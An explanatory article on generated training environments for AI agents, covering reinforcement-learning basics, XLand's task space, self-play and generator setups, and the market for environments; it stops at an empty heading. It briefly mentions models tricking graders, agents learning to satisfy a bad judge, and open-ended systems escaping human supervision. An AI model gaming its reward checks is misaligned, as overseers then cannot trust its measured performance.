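# Generated environments as training data for AI agents: XLand and algorithms that train one another

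## What a generated training environment is

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system acts in an environment, receives a score, and changes its behaviour to score higher. For decades people built these environments by hand, one game or simulator at a time. A generated training environment is one that another program or AI model has produced, usually in large numbers and often during training. DeepMind's *Generally capable agents emerge from open-ended play* (2021) introduced the best-known early case, XLand, a 3D world of games assembled by a program. Since then, language models have begun to write whole environments as computer code. Generated environments are attractive because a program can keep making tasks long after people would have stopped. The worry is that agents may train on tasks, and on rules for judging success, that nobody has read.

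### Learning from reward

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the standard textbook, describes the problem as learning which action to take in each situation to collect the most reward. The learner isn't told the right action and has to discover it by trying different ones.

In a maze with one goal square, the *agent* is whatever moves through the maze, and the *environment* is the program that tracks the walls and the agent's position. At each step the agent receives an *observation* and picks an *action*, and the environment returns a new observation and a *reward*, which is a number. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues at OpenAI built one such environment, RandomMazes, for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2019). The agent observes the 9-by-9 patch of squares around it, can step to any empty neighbouring square, and earns a fixed reward for reaching the goal.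 An attempt, or *episode*, ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 500 steps.

*Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) formally defines an environment as a set of states (in a maze, the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent), a set of actions, a transition function that yields the next state, a reward function, and an observation function that determines how much of the state the agent sees. In code, this takes two functions. One, usually called reset(), sets up the maze and returns the first observation. The other, step(), takes an action and returns the next observation, the reward, and whether the episode has ended. *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) fits a complete word-guessing game into this format in about twenty lines, and nothing in the format requires a human to write them.

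The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. In practice it is a neural network that turns the history of observations into a probability for each action. History matters in the maze because the 9-by-9 patch shows only part of it, and an agent that can't remember a dead end will walk into it again. The *return* is the total reward from one episode. Many algorithms also discount later rewards, making the return r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … for some γ slightly below 1. The maze experiments used γ = 0.999. A reward of 1 then counts for about 0.95 after 50 steps and about 0.67 after 400, so a shorter route gives a higher return even though the reward for reaching the goal is always the same.

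Training starts from a policy with random weights, and the agent blunders about. The training algorithm then makes actions more likely if they came before better returns than usual. A method called GRPO, common in work on language models, shows the arithmetic. It runs a group of attempts at the same task and scores attempt *i* as

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

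Suppose an agent attempts one maze eight times, and gets a reward of 1 for the two attempts that reach the goal and 0 for the others. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each success a score of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58, so the update favours the moves in the successful runs. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every reward equals the mean and the agent learns nothing from them. This is why so much of the work on generated environments concerns their difficulty.

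A *level* is a single layout, like one maze. A *task* is an environment setting together with the goal that earns reward in it, so one maze can hold many tasks, such as reaching the far corner or visiting every square.

### Memorised levels and procedural generation

An agent trained on only ten mazes can earn the same reward by getting better at finding its way or by memorizing ten routes. Testing it on an eleventh maze shows which it has done. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of memorization *overfitting*. For years, reinforcement learning researchers mostly didn't check for it, because the usual benchmarks had agents train and test on the same games.

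Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on RandomMazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agents solved 92% of those mazes and 68% of new ones. With 16,000 training mazes, they solved 99% and 87%. The gap between training and new mazes had nearly closed at 64,000 and was gone at 128,000.

*Procedural generation* means writing a program that makes levels using rules and random choices, so that nobody has to draw 128,000 mazes by hand. RandomMazes picks a random side length between 3 and 25 and carves the passages with Kruskal's algorithm. The algorithm starts with every wall in place, goes through the walls in random order, and removes each one that separates two areas not yet connected. This guarantees a route to the goal, while the random size and wall order make the mazes differ. Researchers can keep some of the levels out of training and use them only for testing.

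*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a set of 16 small video games with generated levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every case and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between their performance on training levels and on new ones. Agents trained on a fixed sequence of levels seemed competent on the early ones, but tests on randomly drawn levels showed that they had learned almost nothing general.

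The test mazes came from the same generator as the training mazes, so the 99% score only measures performance on mazes of that kind. Kruskal's algorithm leaves exactly one route between any two squares, so an agent that always follows the wall on its left will reach the goal, given enough steps. In a maze with loops, the same habit can send it round in circles. Similarly, in earlier experiments by Justesen and colleagues, which Cobbe and colleagues discuss, how well agents performed on human-designed levels depended strongly on which generator had made their training levels.

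Jiang (2023), in *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds*, argues that plain randomising forces the designer to choose an arbitrary mix of levels, and that as the space of possible levels grows, a random draw can become less likely to produce a useful one. For example, a beginner will hardly ever reach the goal in a 25-by-25 maze, and an expert gains nothing from a 3-by-3 one. The agent needs a *curriculum*, an order and mix of tasks that changes as it improves, and with millions of levels an algorithm has to choose it.

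### Algorithms that train one another

The phrase "algorithms that train one another" covers three arrangements. They differ in what the training changes and in where the reward comes from.

In the oldest kind, learners face other learners. If one agent hides in the maze and another seeks it, training changes both policies. A person wrote the rules of the game, which reward the seeker while the hider is in view and the hider while it is not. The hider's task gets harder whenever the seeker improves, even if the walls stay where they are. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, learned by playing this way, and XLand's agents also had co-players. Scores need careful reading, because an agent may win more often only because its opponent has got worse.

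Alternatively, a *generator* can set tasks for a learner. Here the generator lays out the maze, and the learner is still rewarded for reaching the goal. If the generator also learns, it needs its own reward. *Regret*, the best achievable return on a task minus the learner's actual return, is a better choice than rewarding the generator for the learner's failure or success. A generator rewarded for failure would wall off the goal, and one rewarded for success would put the goal beside the start. Both mazes have a regret of 0, because the best return in a sealed maze is 0 and the learner always solves a trivial one. A solvable maze that the learner finishes half the time, for a reward of 1, has a regret of 0.5. The best achievable return is usually unknown, so methods such as PAIRED, which trains a generator on regret, have to estimate it. The generator doesn't have to learn. It can produce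 levels at random while a separate rule picks the ones worth replaying, an approach that Jiang develops at length.

The newest arrangement gives both roles to one language model, using one prompt to have it design a task and another to have it solve the result. Both roles earn rewards, which update the same weights. The solver's reward comes from a *verifier*, the code or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded. The designer's reward depends on how the solver did. In SPADE, for example, it depends on how much a hint improves the solver's return. R-Zero (2025), by contrast, uses separate models for the generator and the learner, which start from the same base but are trained separately.

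A model that uses the same weights to write a test and to take it may misunderstand the subject in the same way both times. Liu and colleagues write that self-play with no outside material cannot produce challenges beyond the model's own knowledge and tends to amplify its errors, so they give their designer documents from a large text collection.

### Rules, written code and learned simulators

In principle, any of these arrangements can use any kind of environment. The kinds differ mainly in who or what supplies the transition function and the reward function.

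For rule-built levels, a person writes the game and a program fills in only details such as where the walls go, how large the maze is and where the goal sits. Procgen is an example. According to *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021), its programs generally place objects at random among the valid positions, and several of its games generate their layouts from grids whose cells repeatedly update according to their neighbours. Such environments are fast; Procgen runs at thousands of steps per second on one processor core. Its designers also believe that more than 99% of its levels are solvable. But a maze generator can only produce mazes. XLand fits this category less neatly, because its programs vary the goals as well as the landscape.

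A language model that writes code can supply the transition and reward functions. It might add keys and locked doors to the maze, or define success as reaching the goal with a key in hand. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to produce 1,000 environments modelled on everyday software such as shopping sites and travel services, each with a database to hold its state. The model also wrote code that compares the database before and after the agent's work, and a language model acting as judge then decides the reward. Written code can describe a far wider range of environments than any fixed set of parameters. A maze built from rules can be too easy or, if a rule is careless, impossible, and an environment written by a model can also reward the wrong behaviour.

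In a learned simulator, a neural network trained on recordings replaces the transition function. It predicts each new frame from earlier frames and the agent's action. *AgentGarten* (2026), a technical report from MirroS Lab, points out that nobody can inspect or edit the rules directly, because they exist only implicitly in the generated history and the network's weights. The generated world can also be inconsistent. Willison (2024), in *4th December 2024*, wrote that in Oasis, an early generated imitation of the game Minecraft, looking straight up at the sky made the model lose the player's location and generate a new world. It is hard for an agent to learn navigation if the layout changes when it looks away. The simulator also provides no reward. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025), in *Genie 3*, explain that Google DeepMind's Genie 3 simulates the results of the agent's actions without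 information about its goal, so something else has to judge success.

A language model can also serve as a text environment by generating the reply to each action. Wang and colleagues reject this option because the model may invent inconsistent facts and every step can require another call to it.

An environment can also combine these kinds. In *AgentGarten*, a conventional game engine holds the state and applies rules written in code, while a neural network generates the images the agent sees. The engine never takes these images as input, so visual errors cannot build up in the underlying state, but they can still mislead the agent, which relies on the images alone.

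### Timeline, 2019 to 2026

The dates for POET, hide-and-seek, PAIRED, OMNI-EPIC and Absolute Zero follow the review of earlier work by Liu and colleagues.

- 2019: POET evolved terrains together with the agents that had to cross them.
- 2019: Baker and colleagues trained agents against one another at hide-and-seek.
- December 2019: Cobbe and colleagues published Procgen.
- 2020: PAIRED trained a generator to propose levels with high regret.
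- July 2021: DeepMind announced XLand.
- 2024: OMNI-EPIC used large general-purpose models to write environments as code.
- December 2024: Google DeepMind showed Genie 2, which turns an image into a 3D world to explore.
- 2025: Absolute Zero had one language model set and solve its own tasks.
- August 2025: Genie 3 generated worlds that respond in real time.
- February 2026: Wang and colleagues released Agent World Model.
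- August 2026: SPADE trained one model both to write multi-step environments and to act in them.
- September 2026: *Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (2026) introduced a way to build environments of rising difficulty for agents that work at a command line.
- October 2026: Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026), in *Genie 4*, announced the next Genie model, with sound and more detailed physics.

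## Deciding whether to generate environments

A builder who needs more training tasks can pay people to write them, have a program make them, or combine the two. Researchers who favour generating tasks by program give four main reasons: human text is running out, building tasks by hand is slow and expensive, practice on many kinds of task produces general skill, and AI beyond human level will need an endless supply of new challenges. Several of these reasons support something narrower than generating environments.

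### The supply of human text

Language models learned most of what they can do by imitating text that people wrote. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) argues that developers have used up most of the high-quality data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. Human data also can't contain theorems or technologies that nobody has found yet. Experience, meaning what an agent observes when it acts, has neither limit, because the agent makes more of it by acting. The paper's example is AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for proving theorems, which started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proving system.

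This is a good argument for learning from experience, but generated environments are only one source of experience. Silver and Sutton mostly have in mind agents that would learn from the world itself over months or years, with rewards based on measurements such as a user's heart rate or exam results. They also expect a learner that keeps improving to outstrip any fixed procedure for making synthetic data. AlphaProof could learn from proofs that no person had read because software can check a formal proof exactly, but nothing can determine as exactly whether a customer in a generated office would have been satisfied.

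### The cost of building by hand

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) argued that making every training environment by hand and working out the right order for them would be slow and expensive. The designers would also have to understand each learner well enough to know what it needs next. Liu and colleagues write that an agent stops improving once it has exhausted a fixed pool of environments, whether people or a model built it.

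Jerry Wu runs Halluminate, a company that sells simulated financial work to AI laboratories. He estimates that the complexity of its environments must double every six to eight months to keep challenging the best models (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). At that rate, complexity would reach eight to sixteen times its starting level in two years. This is a supplier's rule of thumb, and "complexity" here covers longer attempts, harder reasoning and more files, but few human teams could keep up with such growth just by writing environments faster.

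There is some direct evidence that training works better when the supply of environments keeps changing. Liu and colleagues compared SPADE, whose environment designer keeps adapting to the learner, with training on fixed pools of environments. A 30-billion-parameter model trained with SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher across eight held-out benchmarks than it did with the best fixed pool. The comparison doesn't measure how much a builder would have gained by spending the same money on human-made tasks.

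The case for expensive tasks, in Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, begins with what it costs to train on one. Suppose the model makes 64 attempts at a task, each using 500,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) at $15 per million:

0.5 million tokens × $15 per million × 64 attempts = $480.

If a laboratory reuses the task in five training runs, it spends $2,400 on computing power. Mechanize argues that skimping on the task would waste most of that computing power.

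Mechanize sells environments, and its estimate of a task's lifetime cost depends heavily on the inputs. If attempts are a tenth as long and the price per token is a tenth as high, the cost falls to $24. So the argument applies much more to long office or programming jobs than to mazes. It is also an argument for good tasks, whoever makes them, and a generator with a strict filter might supply some. But generating a task saves only the cost of writing it. The learner still has to attempt it, and if all 64 attempts fail because the task is broken, the laboratory spends $480 and the learner learns nothing.

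### Breadth, and the reactions to XLand

DeepMind presented XLand as an answer to a weakness of AlphaZero, which had to train separately on each game. An agent that practised on enough different games might learn skills that work in any of them. *Is DeepMind's new reinforcement learning system a step toward general AI?* (TechTalks, 2021) reports that each agent played around 700,000 games in 4,000 worlds, over 200 billion training steps. According to DeepMind, the agents could then take part in every generated test task zero-shot (without practising on it), except for a handful that were impossible even for a person.

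Some people were thrilled by XLand. Chris Nicholson, whose company Pathmind sold reinforcement learning systems to manufacturers, said "This is the G in AGI" in an interview for *Did DeepMind just make a big step toward more human-like A.I.?* (Kahn, 2021). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can handle as wide a range of tasks as a person. Max Jaderberg, who led the XLand project, called it "one of the essential steps" towards general agents.

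The same results caused alarm on forums about the dangers of AI. One commenter compared the agents to GPT-1, OpenAI's first and rather weak GPT language model, and expected two more papers and far more computing power to bring the equivalent of GPT-3. Others replied that the physics was the same in every task, and that the agents sometimes just moved objects around until something worked.

DeepMind had to do the long training of its XLand agents only once. After that, 30 minutes of extra training on a new task, about 100 million steps, improved the agents greatly, while an agent starting from scratch got almost nowhere in the same time. A criticism from Sathyanaraya Raghavachary, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, is therefore only partly convincing. Raghavachary told TechTalks that XLand was "more of the same" and argued that agents that understood the structure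 of their tasks wouldn't need 200 billion steps.

Clark raised the more serious objection in *Import AI 260*, a newsletter issue from August 2021. Clark was impressed, but noted that the agents had generalised only to unseen games inside the same simulator, and left open how far their abilities would extend. Varied training helps an agent handle the things that varied. In XLand these were the terrain, the objects and the goals, so the results are weak evidence of how an agent would perform in a kitchen or on a spreadsheet.

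*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes AdA, DeepMind's 2023 follow-up agent. AdA learned to adapt quickly to new tasks, but those tasks were still in XLand. According to Silver and Sutton, agents trained in simulators never progressed from closed problems with exact rewards to the open-ended problems of reality. Researchers had meanwhile largely dropped the approach in favour of models trained on human text, which could do far more kinds of things.

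Reinforcement learning then returned as a way to improve those models. *An FAQ on Reinforcement Learning Environments*, which Barber and Denain wrote with the research group Epoch AI, now calls environments central to how the leading laboratories train. The sceptics were right about the XLand agents, which didn't grow into general ones, but training on huge numbers of tasks did matter, as the alarmed readers expected. Those readers had expected it to work without the human text.

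### AI-generating algorithms

Clune's case for generated environments is part of a larger plan. Most researchers look for the components of intelligence one at a time and assume that somebody will eventually assemble them. Clune proposed building an "AI-generating algorithm" that would find the components itself. It rests on three pillars:

- searching automatically for neural-network architectures;
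- learning the learning algorithm, so that a system gets better at picking up new tasks;
- generating effective learning environments, including their rewards and the order in which the learner meets them.

Clune considered the third pillar, generating learning environments, the least studied and probably the hardest. XLand addressed this pillar, since its program made new tasks and adjusted them to the agents' progress. People still designed the agents' architecture and the reinforcement learning algorithm. AdA partly addressed the second pillar, meta-learning the learning algorithm, because its training rewarded the ability to learn within a few tries.

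Clune offers two reasons to think the plan could work. First, learned components keep replacing hand-designed ones in machine learning. Computer vision researchers spent years writing detectors for edges and textures, but from about 2012, networks that learned their own features outperformed those detectors. Second, evolution, a very simple algorithm, has already produced human minds.

Evolution is weaker evidence for the third pillar than it appears. Clune concedes that it used an unfathomable amount of computation. It also took place on a real planet, where no algorithm had to create the chemistry, weather or oceans. So evolution shows that a blind process can produce intelligence in a rich enough world, but not whether a program can create such a world.

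The argument against fixed worlds is stronger. Clune points out that self-play made agents superb at Go and good at virtual football, but no amount of either game would teach an agent to drive or write poetry, because neither game requires those skills. Programs that vary only the rewards inside one predefined environment have much the same limitation. XLand varied more than the rewards, but only within limits its designers set.

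Clune also doubts that a generator should aim directly at a very ambitious goal. Nobody could breed human intelligence from bacteria by selecting for IQ test scores, because every bacterium would score zero. But aiming directly at a skill can work if the learner is already close to it, as is the case for most builders. For example, they may want an agent to file expense reports when it already files some correctly.

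### The open-endedness argument

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, make a related argument with a formal definition. Imagine an observer who has studied everything a system produced up to time *t* and tries to predict what it will produce at a later time *T*. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the error of that prediction and E its average over chance. The output is *novel* if something harder to predict always lies further ahead:

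for every *t* and every *T* > *t*, there is a *T*′ > *T* with E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

It is *learnable* if seeing more of the history always helps:

whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*, E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)].

A system is *open-ended* for an observer if its output is both novel and learnable to that observer. A television showing random static stops being novel once the observer has learned what static looks like. A television that keeps switching between unrelated channels stays novel but isn't learnable, because the earlier channels don't help the observer predict the next. The output of the maze generator RandomMazes also stops being novel once the observer knows how it carves passages, even if it generates another million mazes.

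The argument continues that superhuman AI would have to keep discovering things that people haven't, which would make it open-ended for human observers. A model trained on a fixed dataset can't be open-ended for anyone who can model that dataset. Hughes and colleagues accept that some fixed dataset might be enough in principle, but they think nobody could collect it efficiently in advance, because discovery depends on reacting to what one has just found.

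Synthesising environments may not be necessary. Task generation is only one of four overlapping routes that Hughes and colleagues sketch, and they count letting agents work on the real internet as a form of it. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, also meets their definition of open-endedness even though the rules of Go never changed, but its discoveries were confined to Go.

Generating tasks also doesn't keep a system open-ended for long. XLand's second version had 25 billion possible task variants, yet Hughes and colleagues judge that the novelty of AdA, the agent trained in it, began to level off after about a month of training. They attribute this to the limited richness of the tasks and the size of the agent's network. POET, which evolved terrains for agents to cross, will plateau once its agents can cross every terrain its parameters can describe.

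Language models that write code can describe far more environments, and they have some sense of what people find interesting. In Science News' *Can we train AI to be creative?*, Tim Rocktäschel of Google DeepMind says they make a once "prohibitively large search space" manageable. Other experts worry that open-ended systems could get out of control. Hughes and colleagues share some of that concern, since people can't supervise a system whose products they no longer understand.

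### Where a generator falls short

A model's limited knowledge can make self-play collapse, but this limitation matters less when tasks are easier to set than to solve. For example, a program can quickly multiply two large prime numbers and give the learner the product to factor. The factors are hard to find but easy to check.

A model that generates environments can get facts about the world wrong. If it misunderstands how banks handle disputed payments, it will write a simulated bank that handles them wrongly, and the learner will practise the mistake. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of self-improving AI, warns that errors can build up from one round to the next when the feedback is unreliable. Outside documents, such as those SPADE uses, help prevent these errors, and so do people who know the job.

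Skills may also fail to transfer out of a simulation. The reviewer at TechTalks expected XLand's training to help robots and self-driving cars eventually, but thought the simulated world captured only a tiny part of the real world's complexity. Agents that work on computers should have an easier time because a copied website can have the same buttons and forms as the original, although the messy conditions around them are hard to copy.

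Halluminate's August 2026 benchmark illustrates that mess. Practising deal professionals wrote and reviewed its 88 tasks, which were drawn from anonymised private-equity deals. In one task, the agent had to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails in nine threads, and notes from four meetings, while the terms kept changing. The best of seven leading models averaged 51% across the benchmark. Agents often relied on information that later messages had replaced. Someone who has worked on such deals knows how instructions go out of date, but a generator would need a source for that knowledge.

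### What laboratories pay for

The largest figure in circulation is more than $1 billion, which Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending on environments over the following year, according to a September 2025 report by The Information cited in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on 'environments' to train AI agents*. Wing VC's *RL Environments for Agentic AI* gives a much lower estimate of tens of millions of dollars a year from Anthropic to outside suppliers of coding and computer-use environments. Wing VC invests in this market and has an incentive to make it look big, so its low estimate deserves some weight. The estimate excludes what Anthropic builds itself. Jennifer Li of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz told TechCrunch that all the big laboratories build environments in-house and also look to outside suppliers.

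Some suppliers have grown very fast. The Information reported that Fleet, which sells copies of applications such as Salesforce and Excel, went from $1 million in annualised revenue to more than $60 million within about a year. Fleet was in talks to raise at least $50 million at a valuation of around $750 million. Halluminate, which has nine employees, told Shao that its annualised revenue was in the mid-eight figures and that four of the top five American closed-model laboratories were paying customers.

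Investors funded several other companies in 2026. Deeptune, which simulates workplaces, raised $43 million in March and four months later agreed to a takeover by Mercor, a data supplier, Shao reports. Bespoke Labs, which simulates whole firms down to the support tickets and email, has raised $40 million, including an earlier seed round (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*). Halluminate raised $30 million in October. Plato raised $16 million later that month to simulate jobs (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). Physicl, which supplies 3D scenes for robotics, raised $10 million in November (Bacudo, 2026, *Physicl raises USD $10 million to train physical AI*). Together these five raised about $139 million, far less than the sum Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending in a single year.

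There seems to be no public figure for how much of this supply people make by hand, but the descriptions suggest that they make most of it. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counted more than 35 suppliers and described some of them hiring overseas developers to copy websites such as DoorDash, often for about $20,000 each. OpenAI had bought hundreds of these copies, so it probably spent several million dollars or more on them. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry, found that suppliers struggle to maintain quality as they manage more task builders, a problem that only comes with a large human workforce. Their interviewees also worried about models finding ways to trick the grader, so having people write a task doesn't guarantee that it is sound.

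Physicl is closer to the middle. Its customers pick one of 10,000 3D environments or describe a scene, then change the lighting, camera angle or position of objects to recreate a situation where their model failed. Fully generated environments, such as those in SPADE and Agent World Model, have come mainly from research papers.

### Choosing a mix

People can build a world once and have a program generate tasks for it. If a copied website costs $20,000 and supports 200 tasks, it adds $100 to the cost of each task, much less than Mechanize's figure of $2,400 for training on one task. The useful question for most builders is therefore which parts of an environment to generate.

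| The builder's situation | Sensible choice | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Code can check success exactly, as with proofs, puzzles or mazes | Generated | The checker catches wrong answers even when the generator doesn't know the right one |
| The setting is familiar but its details vary, such as layouts, lighting or customer records | Mixed: people build the setting, a program varies it | The program supplies variety without having to invent the rules |
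| The job depends on professional judgement that nobody has written down | Human-made | A generator is likely to guess, and the learner will practise the guess |
| Each attempt is long and expensive | Human-made, or generated with a person checking each task | One broken task can waste hundreds of dollars in every training run |
| The agent has exhausted a good human-made pool | Mixed: generate harder versions and keep some human-made tasks for testing | Fixed pools run out, and the tests should not share the generator's mistakes |
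| The agent will act in the physical world | Mixed: generated practice first, then real data | Simulators leave out much of what the agent will meet |
| Nobody can say reliably whether an attempt succeeded | None until someone can | More tasks would only train the agent to satisfy a bad judge |

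## How XLand builds its space of tasks

XLand mixes human and generated parts. People at DeepMind wrote the physics, the controls and a small language for stating goals, and programs produce the terrains and games within those limits. Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, define a task as a world, a game and the policies of the other players:

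x = (w, (g₁, …, gₙ), (π₂, …, πₙ)).

Here w is the world at the start of the episode, gᵢ is the goal of player i, and π₂ to πₙ are the other players' policies. The learner is player 1, so its own policy isn't part of the task.

Changing any of the three parts can change what the learner has to do. Suppose two players each want to hold a purple or a yellow sphere. In an open room, the learner should walk to the nearer sphere. If walls block the view along the way, it has to remember where the spheres are. If the other player grabs the purple sphere and runs, the learner should go for the yellow one. If the other player attacks on sight, the learner may need to hide first.

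### Worlds

The terrain is a grid of tiles, which can be flat floors at one of six heights, ramps or diagonal pieces. An algorithm called Wave Function Collapse fills the grid. It picks a square, randomly selects a tile for it, rules out any neighbouring tiles that wouldn't connect properly, and repeats until the grid is full. The largest connected stretch of floor becomes the playing area.

The generator then adds black, purple or yellow cubes, spheres, pyramids and slabs, along with up to three players. Each player has one of two gadgets. The freeze gadget holds an object still for five seconds. The tagging gadget removes an object or a player for three seconds, then returns it to where it started.

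A random world may lack something the game needs, such as the purple cube that a player has to hold. So the program can edit the world so that every player, object and floor named in the game is present and exposed in the playing area. The learner may still be unable to earn any reward, for example because the cube sits on a ledge that no ramp reaches.

### Goals as formulas

Every goal consists of yes-or-no statements about the current state of the world. XLand has four kinds of these relations:

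- near(a, b) is true if a and b are at most a metre apart. A player is 1.65 metres tall.
- see(a, b) is true for a player if b appears in its field of view, and for an object if nothing blocks the straight line between the two centres.
- on(a, floor) is true if a touches the top of a floor of the given colour.
- hold(a, b) is true if player a is carrying object b.

Filling in the players, objects and floors gives 212 relations. In the paper's list, 18 are about holding, 54 about being near, 74 about seeing and 66 about standing or lying on a floor.

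"Not" reverses a relation, "and" joins relations into an *option*, and "or" joins options into a goal. For example, a goal might be

(hold(me, yellow sphere) and on(me, orange floor)) or near(me, purple pyramid).

To compute the reward, the environment gives each relation a 1 if it is true and a 0 if it is false. It takes the lowest value within each option and then the highest value among the options:

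r = max over options (min over the relations in that option).

Suppose the player is holding the yellow sphere next to the purple pyramid, but on a grey floor. The first option is worth min(1, 0) = 0 and the second is worth 1, so the reward is max(0, 1) = 1. If the player walks away from the pyramid, the reward drops to 0.

The environment repeats this calculation at each of the episode's 900 steps, which take two minutes in real time. A player that satisfies its goal for the last 600 steps has an undiscounted return of 600, so succeeding early and staying successful increases the return. The learner receives its own goal in coded form, but not the other players' goals. Its policy doesn't receive the reward either, so the learner has to recognise success from its observations.

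### Scoring a game by hand

Stooke and colleagues wanted to describe games by their structure, without having anyone play them. One of their examples has two players with these goals:

- Player 1: hold(me, yellow sphere)
- Player 2: near(me, yellow pyramid)

"Me" refers to whichever player has the goal. The two relations can be true or false in four combinations:

| Player 1 holds the sphere | Player 2 is near the pyramid | Player 1's reward | Player 2's reward |
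|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| No | Yes | 0 | 1 |
| No | No | 0 | 0 |

*Exploration difficulty* is the fraction of combinations in which no player earns a reward. Only the last row qualifies, so the exploration difficulty is 1/4.

*Competitiveness* is the fraction of combinations in which one player earns a reward and another doesn't, among those where at least one player earns a reward. There are three such rows, and only one player earns a reward in two of them, so the competitiveness is 2/3.

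It is easy to read too much into these scores. If each relation were true half the time, independently of the other, an exploration difficulty of 1/4 would mean a 3/4 chance that at least one player is earning a reward at a given moment. But in a real episode the sphere may be behind a hill, and a player moving at random might never touch it. The competitiveness of 2/3 is also odd for a game in which neither player needs to get in the other's way, but it means only that one player often earns a reward when the other does not.

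Hide and seek needs just one relation:

- Seeker: see(me, opponent)
- Hider: not see(opponent, me)

The hider's "opponent" is the seeker, so both goals depend on whether the seeker sees the hider. If it does, the seeker earns 1 and the hider 0. Otherwise, the hider earns 1 and the seeker 0. Exactly one player always earns a reward, so the exploration difficulty is 0 and the competitiveness is 1. If both players' goal is instead for the yellow pyramid to be near the yellow sphere, they earn rewards together or not at all. The competitiveness is then 0 and the exploration difficulty is 1/2.

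In a game called Capture the Cube, a player earns a reward when a black cube is on its own floor and not on the other player's. Neither player earns a reward if the cube is on neither floor or on both, which are two of the four possible combinations. The exploration difficulty should therefore be 1/2 under the definition, but the paper gives it as 1/4.

A program can compute such scores for any game by listing the combinations. XLand's test games use at most six different relations, so there are at most 2⁶ = 64 combinations to check. The program can also discard games in which the learner's goal is always or never satisfied, such as "see the purple sphere or don't see it", because every policy does equally well in them.

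### Vastness, smoothness and diversity

DeepMind wanted the space of tasks to be vast, smooth and diverse, and each property serves a different purpose.

An agent gains nothing by memorising tasks when the space of tasks is vast, though it can gain from memorising a small set of mazes. Such a space also leaves plenty of tasks to keep for testing.

In a smooth space, a small change to a task changes its demands only slightly. This helps a builder who wants a slightly harder version of a task the learner can already do. In the two-player example, suppose player 1 now earns a reward for holding the sphere only while player 2 is near the pyramid. This changes player 1's reward in one row of the table and raises the exploration difficulty from 1/4 to 1/2. Editing one player's goal can never change the exploration difficulty by more than the fraction of rows in which that player's reward changes.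 Stooke and colleagues prove bounds of this kind for both scores.

Smoothness depends on how you measure a change, though. Adding the single word "not" to a goal reverses its reward in every row, so it is the largest possible edit when measured by the number of rows whose reward changes.

The evidence for terrain comes from an experiment in which Stooke and colleagues made up to 30 small changes to 9-by-9 terrains and compared the lengths of the shortest routes before and after. Smaller changes in tile height generally went with smaller changes in route length. XLand's generator used this pattern to build harder terrains. It started from an open room, altered it repeatedly, and kept the versions that an agent in training could solve sometimes but less than half the time.

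A task space is diverse if many small changes can add up to a very different task. Without diversity, a vast and smooth space might contain only variations on fetching a ball. XLand's tasks range from finding an object to a version of rock-paper-scissors, in which each player can hold a yellow, purple or black sphere and each colour loses to one of the others. To do well, a player has to watch what its opponent picks up and be ready to switch. A program can turn simple games into ones like this by adding, removing or replacing relations.

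### What the large numbers leave out

Stooke and colleagues estimate that there are more than 10¹⁶ possible terrains of 9 by 9 tiles. They count only terrains in which players can move freely around at least half of the area, and they get a lower bound by looking at every second tile. That leaves a 5-by-5 grid with six possible heights per tile. In 200,000 random samples, about 0.07% of such grids let a player get from any tile to any other, so the estimate is

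6²⁵ × 0.0007 ≈ 2 × 10¹⁶.

XLand's creators estimate that it allows more than 10³⁷ two-player games, assuming about 200 relations and goals with three options of three relations each. Each agent played about 700,000 games, a vanishingly small fraction of the total.

These are counts of distinct terrains and reward formulas, not of distinct skills. Swapping yellow and purple throughout a game usually gives a new formula, but a player that can fetch a yellow sphere needs to learn very little to fetch a purple one.

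The figure of 10³⁷ also doesn't show which games a generator will actually produce. When Stooke and colleagues put games together at random, they almost never got a fully competitive one, so agents trained on random games could have seen a very lopsided selection. The team instead searched for games with a given competitiveness and a given *balance*, a rough measure of whether the players' goals are equally hard. Their program starts with a random game, tries small edits to one player's goal, keeps the edit that brings the game closest to the target, and repeats.

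An experiment with XLand's second version more directly tested the value of having many tasks. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* compares agents trained on two sets of tasks of similar size. One set combined 50,000 games with 4,000 different worlds. The other combined the same number of games with 5,000 arrangements of objects in a single empty room, making 250 million tasks. In the empty room, scores started to fall when the agent's main network grew beyond 42 million parameters. With varied terrain, larger networks kept improving up to at least 75 million parameters. The large number of tasks didn't make up for having only one room, but terrain may not explain the whole difference, because the two groups also learned from different teacher agents early in training.

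### Production rules and hidden chemistry

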